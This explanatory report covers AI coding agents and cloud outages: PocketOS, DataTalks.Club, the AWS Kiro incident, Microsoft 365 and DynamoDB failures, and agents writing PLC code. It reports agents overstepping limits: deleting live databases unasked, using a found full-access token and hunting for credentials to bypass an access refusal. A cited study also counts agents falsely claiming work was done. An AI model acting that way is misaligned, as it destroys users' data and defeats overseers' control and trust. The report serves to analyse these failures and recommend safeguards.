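A mistake in cloud infrastructure can do harm much faster than a faulty package, which does none until someone installs it, sometimes years later. An agent with the right credentials can tell the provider to delete a live database, and the deletion can take effect within seconds. In each of the two best-documented cases, an agent deleted a live database and disrupted the people who relied on it. The owner got the data back within a few days, but only because the provider recovered a copy the owner couldn't reach.

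### How a file becomes a real database

Suppose a clinic keeps its appointments in a database on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Its engineers manage the database with Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, in four steps:

1. The engineers write a description of what they want, such as a database with 100 GB of storage.
2. Terraform keeps a state file, which links each entry in the description to a real resource at AWS.
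3. The plan command compares the description with the state file and with the settings AWS reports. It lists the changes that would make them match, but doesn't make them.
4. The apply command makes the changes, normally after a person types "yes", and updates the state file. An auto-approve option skips the question.

Another command, destroy, deletes every resource listed in the state file. An incorrect state file is therefore dangerous even if the description is correct. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to build everything again, and if it lists another project's resources, destroy deletes them.

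AWS can change some settings while a database is running, but others can only be set when the database is created. If an engineer edits one of these, Terraform can apply the change only by deleting the database and creating another. Such a replacement is routine for a web server that stores nothing, but a new database starts out empty.

| Edit to the description | Planned action | Effect on the appointments |
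|---|---|---|
| Increase storage from 100 GB to 200 GB | Update | None |
| Turn on encryption | Delete and recreate | Lost without a backup |
| Rename the entry from "db" to "clinic_db" | Delete and recreate | Lost without a backup |

Suppose a security scan finds that the database isn't encrypted, and the clinic asks an agent to fix this. The agent changes one word in the description, from "false" to "true". AWS can't encrypt an existing database of this type, so Terraform's plan replaces the database and ends with "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". If someone applies the plan, Terraform deletes the database and the appointments in it, creates an empty encrypted one and reports success, and the next security scan passes.

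The deletion appears only in the plan, so a reviewer who read only the edited file would see a sensible security fix. The safe method is to make an encrypted copy from a backup and switch the clinic's software to it.

Renaming an entry has the same result unless the engineer adds a line recording that the entry has moved, because Terraform otherwise treats the old and new names as two different databases.

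Terraform can have AWS make a final backup before it deletes a database, but developers often turn this off for test databases. An agent that used a test project as its example could copy that setting into a live system. Sun and colleagues showed that agents copy flaws in application code, but they didn't test infrastructure files, so it is unclear how often this happens.

### The Cost Explorer interruption

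In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own AI coding agent, had caused an outage at AWS two months earlier. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report and Amazon's reply, which differ as follows.

| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | A customer-facing AWS system | Cost Explorer, which shows customers their cloud spending, in one region |
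| For how long | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | An engineer had broader permissions than expected |
| Second incident | An AWS outage involving Amazon Q Developer | No second incident at AWS |

In both accounts, engineers were using Kiro when the interruption happened, and AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon called the use of AI tools a coincidence. In its published rebuttal, it blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption.

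Amazon did not deny in its statements that Kiro deleted the environment. According to the Financial Times, AWS gave AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although such changes normally required it. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. If the newspaper is right, Kiro chose to delete the environment and its permissions allowed it to. An engineer with the same permissions might have chosen a smaller repair, though people have also deleted live systems by mistake.

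Accounts differ on whether there was a second AWS outage. An AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the other incident happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Accounts also differ somewhat on the reach of the December interruption. Amazon wrote in its rebuttal that the interruption affected one of 39 regions worldwide, and according to a separate statement, that region was one of two in mainland China. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, wrote that Cost Explorer went down for the whole Chinese partition, a group of regions that AWS runs separately from its others. Quinn also described Kiro's action as a teardown and replacement in CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool. In all of these accounts, the failure stopped a billing tool in China and left customers' servers and databases running.

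### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March. One lasted six hours and kept customers from checking out or seeing prices. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 users complained to the outage tracker Downdetector, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

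The Financial Times then obtained an internal briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes. The trend went back to the third quarter of 2025. The newspaper saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays the newspaper's claim that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. CNBC reported that Amazon planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

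Amazon published a correction saying that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had allowed the engineer's error to have a broader impact than it should have.

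The correction doesn't fully address the reported briefing, because it covers only a few recent incidents, while the briefing described a trend over several months. "AI-assisted changes" is also broader than "AI-written code", since it would include a change an engineer made by hand on an agent's advice. Amazon called the other incidents separate and unrelated but didn't describe their causes, so outsiders can't check how many involved AI. The reports about a sign-off rule directly contradict Amazon's denial.

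The wiki incident resembles cases Xu and Wu found, in which agents followed outdated instruction files instead of the code. At Amazon, though, a person read the advice before acting on it, and the outage still happened.

Amazon has continued to encourage engineers to use AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), a memo published in October 2026, tells the company's engineers that AI will be at the centre of software engineering and that they should start using it daily as soon as possible. The memo advises judging engineers by long-term outcomes. It calls measures such as AI usage or the number of code changes "deeply flawed", though it also says they correlate well with useful results. Judging engineers by outcomes should in principle discourage changes that cause outages, but the memo says outcomes can be slow to appear and hard to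 measure.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder described the events about 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

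1. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with a credential.
2. It decided to solve the problem by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created this token to manage web addresses at Railway, its cloud provider, but the token also gave full access to the account.
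4. It sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and Railway deleted it without asking for confirmation. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were lost too. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. This account may not reliably explain the agent's behaviour, but it shows that the rules were in its instructions and didn't prevent the deletion.

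Railway and PocketOS disagree about how far customers could restrict tokens. Crane complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could create tokens for a single workspace or project, but admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make this choice obvious. That choice limits where a token works, but a token for the live project might still have been able to delete that project's database.

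Several articles, including Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, describe a 30-hour outage. By Crane's account, Railway still couldn't say more than 30 hours after the deletion whether it could recover the data, but PocketOS had by then restored the three-month-old backup, and its customers were working again with large gaps in their records. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars at firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

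Railway recovered the database, which took two days according to Computing. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full". An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* records "significant data loss", which matches the early reports but not the final outcome.

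Railway keeps separate disaster backups of customers' data, according to Abdelwahab, but other customers evidently had no assurance that it would use them to reverse an ordinary deletion. In a Railway support thread from the same month, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for help after losing a volume on 13 April, and an employee answered that deletions through Railway's programming interface were immediate and permanent.

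### DataTalks.Club

Two months earlier, an incorrect state file had led an agent to delete the database behind DataTalks.Club's online courses (Alexey Grigorev, 2026, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*).

Grigorev wanted to move a new website to AWS and added it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, although Claude Code had advised keeping the two separate. Sharing the project saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

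The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch, and Claude Code began applying the plan. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one.

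The agent then proposed running Terraform's destroy command, because Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and servers.

AWS deleted the automatic backups along with the database. Grigorev paid for faster support, which added about 10% to the bill, and AWS staff found a backup that wasn't visible to customers. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The backup contained two and a half years of coursework, including 1,943,200 rows in one table.

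Grigorev was watching and could have stopped the command, whereas Crane had no chance to intervene. But in both cases an agent deleted a live system while trying to remove something it treated as disposable, and the same command deleted the backups. A car rental firm can operate for a weekend using emails and payment records, but a hospital that lost three months of medication records for two days could harm patients even if it later recovered them all.

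### What 547 reported failures have in common

Many other users have reported similar mistakes, though few involved so much data. Al Hasan and Biswas collected 16,586 problem reports from the repositories of 13 coding models and tools. They had three language models vote on which reports described safety failures, which narrowed the set to 789. Three people then read those reports and confirmed 547.

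The table shows the four most common types. One report can count under several.

| Type of failure | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction or limit | 221 | 40.4% |
| Deleting or overwriting code or data without permission | 134 | 24.5% |
| Getting around access controls | 100 | 18.3% |
| Claiming, without evidence, to have done something | 86 | 15.7% |

The most common effect was damage to a working system, described in 411 reports. Data loss appeared in 170 reports, a security breach in 101 and a financial loss in 48, with some reports describing more than one effect. More than 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up or configuring systems. Of the failures during setup and configuration, 68.4% were of high or critical severity.

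One report describes an agent taking almost the same step that led to the PocketOS deletion. A user asked the agent to investigate an authorisation error. It searched the user's computer for credentials, took secrets from a configuration file and used them in a command. In both cases, the agent tried to get around a refusal of access when it should have stopped and asked.

These figures don't measure how often agents damage cloud infrastructure. They count a deleted folder on a laptop as a destructive operation, just like a deleted cloud database. The reports come mostly from a few popular tools, especially Claude Code, and companies often don't report serious incidents publicly.

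### How much authority agents have

The best available figures on agents' permissions come from companies that sell ways to restrict them. Teleport, which sells infrastructure access controls, interviewed 205 security and platform leaders in December 2025. Their organisations had between 500 and 10,000 employees, according to InfoQ's *Teleport Report Finds Over-Privileged AI Systems Linked to Fourfold Rise* (2026). Teleport reports that 70% of them said AI systems had more access than a person would get for the same task, and 19% said significantly more.

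Teleport (2026) found that organisations that gave AI excessive permissions had 4.5 times as many security incidents as those that kept permissions to a minimum. The permissions may not have caused the whole difference, since a company that is careless with AI's access is probably careless in other ways too. The survey also covered AI systems in general, so it doesn't show how many coding agents can delete a live database.

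Even finding out afterwards what an agent did can be difficult. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 68% of organisations couldn't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

Cloud providers are giving agents more to do. In July 2026, AWS's DevOps Agent could investigate a network firewall failure and propose a repair for a person to review, according to Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026). MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* (2026) reports that the agent's successor, AWS Ops Agent, came out in December and can help resolve problems as well as investigate them. Another service, AWS Continuum, repairs security flaws. At first, people must approve each repair, but customers can later let it make defined types of repair by itself, according to The Decoder's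 *AWS says AI agents lack business context and security*.

AWS is also adding controls. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) describes an AWS service that gives every agent its own identity and credentials, which should make it easier to limit an agent's access and trace its actions. Delta Air Lines, an AWS customer, keeps its agents under human supervision and, according to MarketBeat, has built a switch that can cut off an agent's traffic within seconds. The switch would help when an agent makes a long series of mistakes, but would probably help less against a single destructive request like the one that cost PocketOS its database.

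### Safeguards that don't rely on the agent's judgment

A written rule works only if the agent follows it, but the safeguards below still work when the agent makes the wrong decision, because another system enforces them or keeps a copy of the data. The table gives a rough judgment of whether each would have helped.

| Safeguard | Cost Explorer | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Probably | Yes, if the token could only manage web addresses | Yes, if the new site had its own account and credentials |
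| Deletion protection | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Separate backups | Unclear | Yes, by limiting the loss | Yes, by speeding up recovery |
| Second approver | Probably | Only if Railway required one | Only if the approver checked what destroy would delete |

With **narrow permissions**, the provider refuses any request outside the agent's job. With infrastructure as code, a team can let the agent prepare a plan using read-only credentials for the live system. A separate program, with credentials the agent can't reach, applies the plan after approval. The team must also keep more powerful credentials off the machine where the agent works, because the agent may find and use them. Some agents need permission to delete things, so this safeguard can't cover every task.

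**Deletion protection** makes the provider refuse to delete a resource until someone turns the protection off. Grigorev has now enabled it in both Terraform and AWS. The AWS setting is stronger because an agent that edits the Terraform files could remove the protection there in the same change that deletes the resource. But an agent with permission to change the AWS setting could turn that off too, so teams should withhold that permission. Railway lets users undo deletions made through its programming interface within 48 hours (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026). This helps only if someone notices the loss in time, and neither method protects against an agent that fills a database with wrong values.

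**Separate backups** limit the loss to whatever has changed since the last copy. If a company makes a backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 11 p.m., the company loses 21 hours of changes. Grigorev now keeps backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automated process also restores a backup to a new database and checks that it can read the data. Without this test, a company may not discover that a backup doesn't work until it needs it.

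A second approver can catch a deletion that the agent and its user have overlooked, provided the system won't proceed without approval. The approver needs to see the plan as well as the edited file. One database deletion is easy to miss in a long plan, so a team can have a program flag every deletion of stored data and send those changes to a person. An approving agent that runs on the same model may make the same mistaken assumption as the first agent. As described earlier, many of agents' changes to deployment files currently get no outside review.

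Several safeguards can fail together if one credential controls them all. At PocketOS, the token that could delete the database could also delete its backups. A team with better tools could make the same mistake by letting one administrator role turn off deletion protection, erase backups and approve changes. Giving each of these powers to a different role would make an agent's error much less likely to defeat every safeguard.

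A backup with another provider also protects against mistakes by the cloud company. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of a $124 billion Australian fund, including the copies in other regions. The fund recovered because it had a backup with another company, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024). In May 2026, a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's account, which took Railway offline. Railway's customers could not have relied on its 48-hour undo during the outage.

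## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Deletion protection and separate backups help when an agent destroys something in a single step, but they do less against a defect that has passed its tests and is already running on every server. Such a defect cut off Outlook email around the world for almost 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026. Microsoft ruled out both AI and a cyberattack as causes. The outage is still relevant because the defect got past load testing, a staged rollout, automatic rerouting and rollback, and the same safeguards would be relied on to contain an agent's mistake.

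Microsoft 365 is a subscription service with about 430 million users. It includes Teams, which people use for chat and meetings, and Exchange Online, the email and calendar service behind Outlook. Microsoft blamed the outage on "a technical issue not related to cyber or AI", according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). El Cronista (2026) reports that Microsoft's later post-incident report also ruled out the use of AI tools. Outsiders can't check this because the faulty code isn't public.

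### A defect that stayed hidden for three months

Connections to many Microsoft 365 services pass through networking gateway servers. In July 2026, Microsoft changed the software on these servers to fix an earlier problem. Microsoft released the change in stages over several weeks, and it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage*, which draws on Microsoft's preliminary report.

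The change contained a latent defect that could cause lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use something that many tasks share, such as a list of open connections. If each task holds the lock for a millisecond, the server can complete at most 1,000 tasks a second, however powerful it is. The waits are short if 900 tasks arrive each second, but if 1,100 arrive, the queue grows by 100 tasks every second, and the waiting tasks use up memory and processor time until the server stops responding.

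Newer machines were more vulnerable because they have more processor cores, so more tasks can run at once and compete for the lock. Charles Lamanna, the executive in charge of Microsoft 365, said in a statement that Microsoft's load tests had mostly used different traffic and weaker machines with fewer cores (quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, 2026).

A staged rollout can reveal a fault only if something triggers it during the rollout. If the triggering conditions arise on one day in a hundred, a three-week rollout has about a 19% chance of including such a day. A 90% chance would require about 230 days. Few teams could wait that long, especially for a security fix. Testing with realistic traffic on the newest hardware would probably have been a more practical way to find this defect than a slower rollout.

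A fault like this can also look minor early in a rollout. If 5% of the servers have the change and some of them stall, the other 95% can easily take over their traffic. Engineers might see a few unexplained restarts and continue the rollout. The defect can bring down the whole service only after the change has reached most of the servers, when it is too late for a staged rollout to limit the damage.

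### How rerouting spread the failure

At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, Teams traffic moved from a separate gateway to the primary one, which also serves Exchange Online. Such moves are routine and normally protect users from disruption. But nearly 14% of the primary gateway's capacity was out of service because of an unrelated problem the day before. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions. The failures spread about 15 hours after the move, as US traffic peaked.

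When a server stops responding, Microsoft's systems send its users to other servers. The table uses made-up numbers to show how this can go wrong in a gateway with 100 servers, each of which stalls above 100 units of traffic.

| Situation at peak | Working servers | Total traffic | Traffic per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100 | 7,800 | 78 |
| Teams traffic arrives | 100 | 8,300 | 83 |
| 14 servers are out | 86 | 7,800 | 91 |
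| Both | 86 | 8,300 | 97 |
| Both, and four more servers stall | 82 | 8,300 | 101 |

In this example, the gateway can handle the Teams traffic and the missing servers together. But if four more servers stall, rerouting pushes all the others over their limit. If all 100 servers had been available at the start, the same four failures would have raised the load to only 86.

More than 80% of the real gateway's servers stopped responding in less than two hours. Lamanna gave that figure for the whole fleet, but El Cronista's account of the later report gives it for North America alone.

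Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of capacity units, with barriers between them and between regions that should have contained the failure. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the barriers didn't hold because of "a separate issue", which Lamanna did not describe. The lock defect made servers stall, but this second fault turned a regional problem into a global one, and much less is public about it.

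### Why the repair took a day

Information Age and El Cronista give the main times, shown here in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November, 16:20 | Engineers receive an alert about Exchange Online |
| 19:20 | They establish that missing servers, and not a general rise in traffic, are causing the overload |
| 22:00 | Restarts and other early repairs have not worked |
| 13 November, 00:30 | They find that competing processes are blocking connections |
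| 07:20 | They have reversed the July change on some of the servers |
| About 10:00 | The service begins to stabilise |
| 16:10 | The main disruption ends |
| 14 November, 04:15 | Microsoft declares the incident resolved |

Engineers needed about eight hours to identify the blocked connections and almost seven more to start reversing the change. Lamanna said the usual tools couldn't quickly undo a change several months old. These tools included rollback and feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on or off without a new release.

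Lamanna didn't explain exactly why the tools failed, but older changes are generally harder to roll back. Returning a program to its July version also removes everything added since, including fixes that other software may now rely on. Microsoft's engineers instead wrote an update that restored only the earlier connection-handling code, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*.

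Installing the update was also slow, because engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, apply the update, restart it again and return it to use. Servers restarted without the update kept failing because of the traffic waiting for them. In the example above, if 80 of the 100 servers are down, the remaining 20 face 415 units each, more than four times their limit. Restarting one more server lowers the load only to 395 units each, so it stalls too.

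The engineers therefore switched off some automatic rerouting and repaired large blocks of servers at a time, in some cases more than half a region. They then let traffic return gradually. Microsoft's automated recovery tools could not do this because nobody had designed them for such a broad failure.

Microsoft had an easier change to undo in October 2025, when its cloud platform, Azure, had an outage. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *After AWS, Microsoft Faces Wide Azure Outage Before Earnings* reports that an inadvertent configuration change triggered it. Engineers restored the last configuration known to work, and the outage lasted a little over eight hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. The two outages differed in other ways, so the age of the change may explain only part of the difference.

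Coding agents could make an old fault harder to find by adding more changes on top of it. A team that makes 20 changes a day makes 2,000 in a hundred days, or 6,000 if agents triple its pace. The extra changes hardly matter if engineers can reproduce the failure, because they can repeatedly test the midpoint of the remaining history and discard half of it. That takes about 11 tests for 2,000 changes and 13 for 6,000. But Microsoft's load tests had not triggered this defect, and without a test that does, engineers have to infer which change caused it from the behaviour of failing servers.

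### What survived and what the outage cost

Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint could move off the faulty gateway, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Exchange Online couldn't move. Email waited in queues, and Microsoft later delivered all of it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled* (2026).

A mail server that can't deliver a message keeps trying for a set period, then normally returns it to the sender. El Cronista reports that Microsoft extended this period from 24 to 48 hours. The main disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, and clearing the backlog took longer, so some of the earliest messages might have reached the limit without the extension. Their senders would have had to notice the failure and send them again.

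Accounts of the harm to Britain's National Health Service (NHS) conflict. IBTimes Australia reports that the outage affected hundreds of hospitals, doctors' practices and community services, that some operations were cancelled, and that urgent referrals, including for cancer, were disrupted. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Microsoft* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that the NHS rescheduled some operations because managers and medical staff couldn't communicate normally. But LBC's Chay Quinn reports in *Worldwide Microsoft outage did not put NHS patients at risk, minister claims* that Ian Murray, a minister, told Parliament the government knew of no delays or patients in danger. An opposition politician replied that at least 47 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and ambulances, had reported difficulties.

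Murray's answer is weak evidence that there were no delays, since people in the health service had described delays during the outage. Pharmacists said prescriptions were delayed because they couldn't reach doctors' offices, according to Arab News' *England’s health service triggers contingency after Microsoft outage*. A union leader also said a backlog was growing because staff who answered emergency calls couldn't pass on patients' details in the usual way.

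The most critical services kept running. The same union leader thought that life-threatening call-outs were unaffected. Whittaker reports in *Microsoft outage sparks chaos across NHS, police and schools* that hospitals in Leeds and London told patients that appointments or procedures were going ahead. None of these accounts mentions a death or serious injury. Hospitals lost a means of communication but mostly kept the systems they use to treat patients, and staff could use telephones and paper instead. Murray acknowledged that a longer outage could have been more serious.

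Anderson Economic Group, a US consultancy, estimated the worldwide loss at about $7 billion, or about $91 per affected person per day. Antena 3's *Las 18 horas de desconexión de Microsoft* reports that the firm assumed most of the 430 million users were only inconvenienced, while up to 26 million people on Thursday and 51 million on Friday were disrupted enough to cause economic losses. The firm's head, Patrick Anderson, called the estimate a starting point because so little information was available.

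CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the firm puts direct losses from the 2003 blackout, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the US and Canada, at nearly $10.7 billion in today's money. The day without email cost the world an estimated $7 billion, about two-thirds as much. That is also seven times the property-damage threshold in California's SB 53, but the estimate covers lost productivity rather than property damage. The failure was very expensive but recoverable, since service returned and the email arrived.

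### A similar failure at Amazon

Amazon published a more detailed account of its October 2025 cloud outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to a latent defect in the automation behind DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services rely on. The summary doesn't mention AI.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. Amazon constantly adds and removes the machines at those addresses, so a program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists which ones to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently so that the system keeps working if one fails. In the Northern Virginia region, late on 19 October, this happened:

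1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address. Its check was now out of date, so it replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted plans much older than its own, including the one the first had just applied. This removed every network address for DynamoDB in the region.

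This is a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. It also left the automation unable to apply further plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand. They finished the repair after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours.

Much of the remaining delay came from EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management system holds a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that it must keep renewing using DynamoDB. Many leases ran out during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that they expired before it could finish, and each failed attempt added to the queue. Amazon had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited new requests and restarted some management machines, and all the leases were restored about three hours after the DNS repair.

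A backlog of network settings then caused new virtual servers to start before their settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks. The checks removed working equipment from service until engineers switched off the automatic removal. Virtual servers already running before the outage stayed healthy, but programs on them that needed DynamoDB or other affected services could still fail.

At both companies, features meant to improve reliability helped to cause or spread the failure. Microsoft's rerouting overloaded healthy servers, and Amazon's independent Enactors overwrote each other's work. Removing the original fault wasn't enough to restore service, because a backlog had built up in the meantime. Even if a team reverts an agent's mistake within minutes, the outage may continue for hours in systems the agent never touched.

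After its outage, Amazon disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct the race condition. It also planned to test how EC2 recovers its leases and to limit the amount of equipment that health checks can remove. Microsoft plans to divide its gateway into smaller failure zones and to change how it redistributes traffic. These measures should limit the damage from similar faults, whether a person or an agent introduces them.

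### Did AI cause November's outages?

In the week after Microsoft's outage began, Apple, United Airlines and the US National Security Agency (NSA) also had technical failures, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the United States. Many people suspected that the failures had a common cause.

*Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) blames AI hype for the outages. Allen, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argues that the hype has led executives to make bad decisions, including cutting staff and relying on language models to write code. Allen also thinks it has weakened government security and made engineers less careful, and admits to approving code that needed a more thorough review.

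The companies' findings don't support a direct link between the outages. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Apple, United and the FAA all blamed technical problems and ruled out hackers. The FAA's problem began with a router in Arkansas and has no obvious connection to Microsoft's lock defect. Officials didn't give a cause for the NSA's failure.

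These findings do little to weaken Allen's broader argument. Ruling out hackers doesn't rule out code written by AI, and only Microsoft explicitly ruled out both. Even Microsoft's statement doesn't rule out that staff cuts or hurried reviews let a human mistake through. But Allen's admission shows only that AI can tempt an experienced engineer to review less carefully. It doesn't connect a careless review to any of these outages.

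AI plausibly contributes to some outages. Amazon said that an engineer caused an incident at its shopping site in March by following an AI tool's inaccurate advice. But the week of outages in November is poor evidence of a wider pattern, because large organisations have technical failures all the time, and people look for a connection when several happen close together. Anderson told CBS News that 2026 had brought more disruptions from outages and cyberattacks than any other time since 2003. That could reflect worse software, more attacks or greater dependence on a few providers.

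Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, suggested an indirect link when he said that authorities had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions happened because companies were patching flaws "on much larger scale" than before. AI models have found thousands of flaws in recent months, as Deutscher notes, so administrators have more fixes to install and less time to prepare each one. The rush to repair PHP in October shows how this pressure arises.

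Clayton's explanation doesn't fit Microsoft's outage well. The July change was a fix, but Microsoft has not described it as a security patch, and the rollout took several weeks, so it was hardly rushed. No one has publicly tied the FAA's router problem to patching either. Hurried fixes may have caused some of the other failures, but officials have published no evidence that would let outsiders check.

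Companies could settle much of the argument by publishing a few more facts about each failed change, such as whether an agent wrote it, who reviewed it, and whether it was an urgent repair. Amazon described its DNS failure almost minute by minute but didn't say who or what wrote the faulty check.

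## AI agents that write control code for plants and utilities

Microsoft's faulty gateways delayed email, but people could still read it a day later. A similar mistake in an industrial controller could overfill a tank or start a machine while someone is repairing it. Agents now write programs for these controllers, and many of the programs fail or break safety rules when researchers run them in simulated factories. A bad program could do harm in a real plant only if it also got past engineers' tests and any protection that works without the controller.

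### How a PLC runs a program

A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeatedly reads sensors, runs its whole program and sets outputs for as long as the plant runs. Each cycle, called a scan, might take 10 milliseconds on a fast machine or a second in a slow chemical process.

Suppose a PLC controls the pump that fills a water tank. The program should switch the pump on below 40% and off above 90%. In between, it should leave the pump as it is, so the PLC has to store the pump's state from one scan to the next. If an agent leaves this out and writes "on below 40%, otherwise off", the program still compiles and the tank still gets water, but the level hovers around 40% and the pump may switch on and off every few seconds until the motor wears out.

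### From a written description to a running plant

Koziolek, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Spec2Control*, describe how control programs usually get written and tested. The main steps are:

1. A contractor writes a control narrative, a document of anywhere from 5 to more than 500 pages that describes how the plant should behave. It might require that acid flow into a reactor only while the reactor is between 20% and 90% full.
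2. An engineer builds the program, mostly by connecting function blocks, which are ready-made components for jobs such as reading a level sensor or operating a valve.
3. The team runs the program against simulated equipment, then demonstrates the control system in a factory acceptance test.
4. Engineers load the program onto the controllers at the site and commission the plant, checking the devices and starting up the process.

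Programming the controls for a mid-sized plant can keep ten engineers busy for more than a year. Later changes are much smaller. An engineer opens the saved project, edits it and loads it again, sometimes while the plant is running. The owner may have no simulator and no chance to stop production for a full test, so these edits may get far less testing than the original program did.

### Siemens' Eigen Engineering Agent

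Siemens released its Eigen Engineering Agent for general use on 20 April 2026. The agent works inside TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program and configure Siemens controllers. It writes and adapts PLC code, creates test routines, fixes compile errors, configures devices and builds operator screens. According to Siemens' *10 ways Industrial AI is changing how engineers work*, it can also read electrical design files and turn a plain-language description of a machine into a complete project within minutes.

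The agent plans a task, carries it out, checks the result against the project's requirements and corrects its own work without help. An engineer then reviews the work. Siemens' *How generative AI transforms automation engineering* shows a workflow in which the user reviews the generated code before importing it into the project. Siemens doesn't describe the agent loading a program onto a running controller, but *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) lists deployment among the functions of another Siemens tool, Engineering Copilot TIA.

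More than 100 companies in 19 countries took part in the pilot, according to Siemens (2026). It names three users, none of which is a utility:

- Prism Systems automates warehouses, car plants, food factories and paper mills.
- CASMT builds production lines for electric vehicles.
- ANDRITZ Metals supplies metal-processing plants.

All three build systems for other companies, so a list of the agent's users doesn't show which plants end up running its code.

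Siemens claims that the agent works two to five times faster than manual methods, makes engineering 50% more efficient and improves "solution quality" by up to 80%. The company doesn't say how it measured quality or how many errors the agent misses when it checks its own work.

### ABB's Spec2Control

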